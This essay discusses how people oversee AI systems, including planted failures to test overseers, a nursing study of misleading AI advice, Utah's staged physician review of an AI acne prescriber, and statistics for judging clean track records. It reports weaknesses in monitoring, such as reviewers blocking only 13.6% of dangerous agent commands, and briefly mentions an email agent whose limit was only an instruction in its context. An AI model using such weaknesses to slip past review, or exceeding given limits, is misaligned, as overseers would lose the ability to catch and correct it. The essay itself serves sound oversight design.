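Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction made performance worse, but the differences are tiny. In their discussion they report no change, with a slight tendency towards worse performance. The clearest effect was that sceptical participants gained a little less from correct advice, and they were hardly any better protected against wrong advice.

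Experiencing failures didn't help these participants either. After 72 trials in which the advice got worse, both groups performed about as well as they had before the decline. They had noticed it, because their trust fell, and their trust did not recover when the advice improved. But nobody told them which advice had been wrong, and they could check it only by eye, whereas the students in the spacecraft simulator could look up the raw data. Caution seems more likely to prevent errors when people have a way to find them. Repetition may also matter, since Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a warning that stayed on the screen did reduce overreliance.

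### Testing people with an AI at its worst

Organisations can also use planted failures to decide whether to adopt an AI. In Joint Activity Testing, researchers measure how people perform with an AI when its output is good, middling and poor, and report each result separately. Its developers describe the method in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They had 450 nursing students and about a dozen licensed nurses review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They measured performance by how well these ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

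Nurses did 53% to 67% better with the AI's best predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. A drop of 100% means they no longer told emergencies apart from other cases at all, and a larger drop means they were more worried about the other cases than about the emergencies. They had handled some of the same cases easily without the AI.

An average would hide the harm from misleading predictions. Suppose the AI improves performance by 60%, its best result, in 99 cases and reduces it by 110%, its most misleading result, in one. The average improvement is still about 58%. Reporting the results separately shows what happens in the bad case, but someone still has to estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. The test probably also overstates how well nurses would do on a real ward, because misleading predictions were fairly common in it.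 If they were much rarer on a real ward, the prevalence effect gives little reason to expect nurses to catch a larger share of them.

The ratings measured beliefs about patients, not about the AI's reliability. The developers say that nurses did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that effort didn't explain the results. The developers are also building software for such tests, so they have an interest in showing that the tests are needed.

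### Keeping planted failures out of the track record

Planted failures can make an overseer think a system fails more often than it does. Suppose System B, which fails severely once in 1,000 tasks, does 10,000 tasks, and its developer plants a failure in one of every 100. An overseer who catches everything will see about 10 real failures and 100 planted ones. If the planted failures aren't labeled, the system appears to fail 11 times as often as it does, and the overseer might replace it with a worse one. Overestimating the failure rate might not make the overseer cautious, either, since people in the button experiments overestimated the chance of a large loss and still took the gamble.

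Telling overseers afterwards which failures were planted should correct the track record they see, but if planting works by making danger seem common, it might also remove the benefit. Becker and colleagues think planting does work this way, although they inferred this from how well people searched and did not measure what people believed. Their last experiment suggests that labels don't remove the benefit. Planting helped both the participants who got feedback identifying each planted target and those who got none. Only the group with feedback improved at finding the kind of target that the researchers rarely planted. People may still search harder when they know that most of the targets were planted.

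Overseers could learn from the labels to dismiss real dangers, though. In the example, about 91% of the failures are planted, so an overseer who sees one could reasonably assume it is a drill. Screeners have to flag a threat before they learn whether it was real, and an overseer of an agent should likewise have to block a command before finding out whether it was planted.

Counting planted failures separately also helps an overseer estimate how many real failures occurred. If an overseer catches 60 of 100 planted failures and 6 real ones, the best estimate is that about 10 real ones occurred. A record with no observed failures needs the same correction. The permission-prompt testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If an overseer catches the same share of severe failures and sees none in 300 tasks, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is about 7%, not the 1% it would be if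 they caught every failure. These estimates assume that planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. If the overseer in the first example catches only 30% of real failures, the best estimate is about 20, not 10.

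## Review that loosens as the record grows: an AI prescriber in Utah

An organisation that starts by reviewing everything an AI does will usually want to review less once the AI has done well for a while. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of this kind in Utah. Its app prescribes acne treatment to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the AI assesses the acne and picks a treatment. Physicians check every prescription at first and only a sample later, so the state has to decide how much to trust a short clean record.

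### Three stages of review

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for Nolla for 12 months and stresses that this is not an endorsement. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the stages:

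- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
- After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a human.

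ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last check as a weekly sample, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists a monthly sample of at least 10%.

To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The AI must also have missed no "hard stops", the rules that exclude, for example, patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, stop the AI from prescribing on its own and return to full physician review.

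The last stage can't begin before 28 December 2026, and neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published results by early December. The nearest evidence comes from Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions in another Utah pilot. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

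An agreement rate, like the approval rates for coding agents, measures only how much people rely on the AI. A physician who approved every prescription without reading it would produce 100% agreement and help Nolla pass. Careful physicians may also shift towards the AI's choice if they see it first, as the analysts working with Claude Code did. They could avoid this by writing down their own prescription before seeing the AI's. Planted errors would show whether physicians were reading the prescriptions.

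### What a clean stage can show

Suppose nobody finds a severe error at any stage, and 10,000 patients use the app in the last stage, so physicians review 1,000 of them.

| Cases reviewed | Upper bound on severe errors | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3.0% | 90% | 99% |
| First 500 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| Last stage, 1,000 of 10,000 | 0.3% | 37% | 90% |

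Serious harm from a wrongly chosen acne cream is probably much rarer than 0.6%. If a safe AI seriously harmed one patient in 10,000 and a dangerous one harmed one in 1,000, the safe one would be only about 1.6 times as likely to have a clean record after 500 patients. The state would therefore learn little about serious harm before deciding whether to move to sampling.

The bounds also assume that physicians recognise every severe error. In the first stage, physicians stop bad prescriptions before anyone uses them, so an absence of harm reflects the AI and the physicians together. To judge the AI alone, the state needs to know how many prescriptions physicians rejected as dangerous.

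The early stages are much better at exposing common errors than rare ones. An AI that physicians agree with only 91% of the time in the long run would have about a 10% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100 by luck. But a physician who prefers a different cream lowers the agreement rate as much as one who spots a dangerous prescription. The separate requirements for hard stops and adverse events partly make up for this.

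Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, its chief medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. If none of them contained a severe error, the upper bound on the severe error rate would be 0.03%, provided that the cases resembled real patients. Nolla has instead published a rate of agreement with clinicians, which was more than 96% in real-world cases. If that rate held across 10,000 cases, clinicians would have disagreed with up to 400 recommendations, and the rate doesn't show whether any of those were dangerous.

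### A short list of drugs

The pilot's main protection against severe harm is its limit on which drugs the AI can prescribe. The AI can choose creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but no oral drugs. This rules out isotretinoin, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects.

Suppose the worst harm from a cream is a loss of 20 units, the same as for a System A failure, and the worst harm from an oral drug is a loss of 10,000. After 500 clean cases with each, the upper bound on expected loss is 0.12 units per patient for the cream and 60 for the oral drug. The state would need about 250,000 clean cases with the oral drug to lower that bound from 60 to 0.12.

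This protection depends on how Nolla enforces the list. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company says its system can select only from preapproved treatments. If so, the limit is much stronger than the one Summer Yue gave her email agent, which existed only as an instruction in its context. The hard stops are weaker than the drug list because some depend on what patients report, and a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant will pass the check.

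Restricting the app to mild drugs also doesn't limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis. If the app mistakes a more serious skin disease for acne, the patient may lose weeks using a harmless cream. Nolla's weekly check-ins should catch some of these cases, since the company refers patients who don't improve to a clinician.

### Sampling by stakes

Once physicians stop reviewing every case, which cases they review matters as much as how many. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are high-stakes, such as changing a live database. Ten actions are severe failures, all of them high-stakes. A reviewer has time to check 200 actions.

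| | 200 actions at random | The 200 high-stakes actions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures among them | 0.2 on average | 10 |
| Failures caught if the reviewer notices 13.6% | 0.03 on average | 1.4 on average |
| Chance of catching at least one | 3% | 77% |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. If a careless reviewer misses the same proportion of failures under either method, reviewing by stakes still finds 50 times as many. The real advantage may be larger, because people usually miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and severe failures are one in 20 actions in the high-stakes group but one in 1,000 overall.

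The method fails if the sorting is wrong. Suppose three of the ten failures are in the group marked low-stakes. A reviewer who spends 50 of the 200 checks on random low-stakes actions has about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. Those 50 checks are more useful for testing the sorting. If 5% of the actions marked low-stakes are really high-stakes, the 50 checks have a 92% chance of including at least one, and the organisation can then fix the sorting rule.

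In Utah's last stage, reviewers check a sample of cases and every side effect and referral. The sample should catch repeated errors quickly. If a fault affects 20 patients in a month, a random 10% sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one, compared with 10% if it affects a single patient. Reviewers see a side effect only after a patient reports it, and they see a referral only if the AI recognises a difficult case. Nolla could add reviews of a group chosen in advance, such as patients who take other medicines or whose photographs the AI found hard to classify.

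The state may soon stop counting such checks as proper review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, posted on 24 November, under which "meaningful review" means that a clinician evaluates each output before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count, nor would review by a clinician with too little time or too many outputs to judge. An AI that acts without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's. The draft would therefore keep Nolla's later stages in the experimental programme, however good the record became.

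### Systems that must almost never fail

Some systems have to do work in which one failure could kill many people, and limiting them to a list of mild options cannot prevent that. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that often no one can demonstrate the reliability such software needs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that the discussions behind that paper began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software or 342 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

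According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A clean record supports a modest extension. An observer who starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior and sees *n* clean tasks should put the chance of another *m* clean tasks at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 500 clean tasks, the chance is 91% for the next 50 tasks, 50% for the next 500 and 5% for the next 10,000. Someone with no other evidence should therefore expand a dangerous system's use in small steps, because 500 clean cases don't justify a jump to thousands.

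Assessors usually have evidence besides the track record, such as the system's design, but they would have to invent numbers to turn it into a full prior. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids most of that invention. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, then finds the most pessimistic estimate that fits both the belief and the record.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system's design makes severe failure impossible, and has no opinion about how often it would fail otherwise. Write θ for the 90% and *p* for the unknown failure rate if the design is flawed. After *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next one fails severely is

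(1 − θ) × *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The top of the fraction is the chance that the design is flawed and the system still completes *n* clean tasks, then fails the next one. The bottom is the total chance of *n* clean tasks. If *p* is large, a clean record is very unlikely, so having one nearly rules out a large *p*. If *p* is tiny, the next task is unlikely to fail. The risk is highest in between, when *p* is a little over 1/*n*. For 500 clean tasks, that is about 0.2%, and the formula gives a risk of 0.0079%, or about 1 in 12,700.

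| Confidence that severe failure is impossible | Worst-case risk on the next task after 100 clean tasks | After 500 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 360 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 90% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 12,700 |
| 99% | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 135,000 |

Five times as many clean tasks cut the worst-case risk to about a fifth. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% cuts it to about a tenth, so a better safety argument can reduce the risk more than hundreds of extra cases. But someone has to justify the 99%. A developer will be tempted to choose a flattering figure, and the arithmetic can't reveal a design flaw nobody thought of.

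### When to start the record again

A rule that loosens review needs a matching rule for tightening it. Utah has made Doctronic's rule stricter. Originally, the AI could move past full review after 250 prescriptions in total. Because it handles about 190 drugs, a group of drugs might have reached the next stage after only five cases. Five cases without an error leave an upper bound of 45% on the error rate. Each group now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, which lower the bound to 1.2% if none contains an error. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs.

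A new task or a new kind of patient should likewise start a new record. Nolla's medical adviser hopes to include patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A record of 500 adults with acne would provide some evidence about teenagers with acne but almost none about contraception. The agreement already requires the parties to sign a written amendment before the protocol changes, and the signing would be a natural time to return to the first stage.

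Model updates are harder to handle, because a developer who has to start over after every small change may never finish a stage. One compromise is to run the new version on cases that physicians have already reviewed. If it gives the same prescription in 490 out of 500, physicians need to review only the ten that changed. They could then check each of the next 100 real prescriptions before it is issued, since matching answers on old cases can't show how the new version will handle an unfamiliar one.

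After a near miss, the organisation should tighten review before it knows the cause. Suppose the monthly 10% sample includes one pregnant patient whom the AI should have turned away, but who was not harmed. The best estimate is that about ten patients were in the same position, nine of them outside the sample. Physicians should check every recent case for that mistake and approve similar prescriptions in advance until Nolla has fixed the fault. Utah's published rules require review of any case where a physician disagrees with the AI, but the whole pilot returns to full review only after a more serious event, such as a critical system failure or severe harm to a patient.

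Strict rules can also discourage a company from looking for problems if every near miss it finds brings back weeks of expensive review. Utah tries to limit this by telling companies to treat a referral to a human as the AI working correctly, and by having independent auditors examine the AI's decisions.

### When review costs more than it saves

Full review may not be worth its cost when mistakes are mild and easy to reverse. Suppose physician review costs $10 per patient, and the AI picks a worse cream for 4% of patients, each of whom suffers $50 worth of irritation and delay. Perfect review would then prevent $2 of harm per patient, which is less than it costs. Nolla charges $4.99 a month, so permanent review by two physicians could also raise the price enough that some patients would go untreated.

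This is a good argument against reviewing everything forever, but it is weak against reviewing the first 100 patients, because early review provides information that can protect all later patients. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the AI has a flaw that does $50 of harm to one patient in five. Over the next 10,000 patients, the expected harm is $5,000. Reviewing the first 100 costs $1,000 and would almost certainly expose the flaw if it exists.

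Review can be worth its cost when failures are severe. If Nolla added an oral drug that did $100,000 of harm to one patient in 1,000, each review would be worth up to $100. If physicians caught only the same share of dangerous prescriptions as the paid testers caught of dangerous commands, each review would still be worth $13.60, which is more than it cost.
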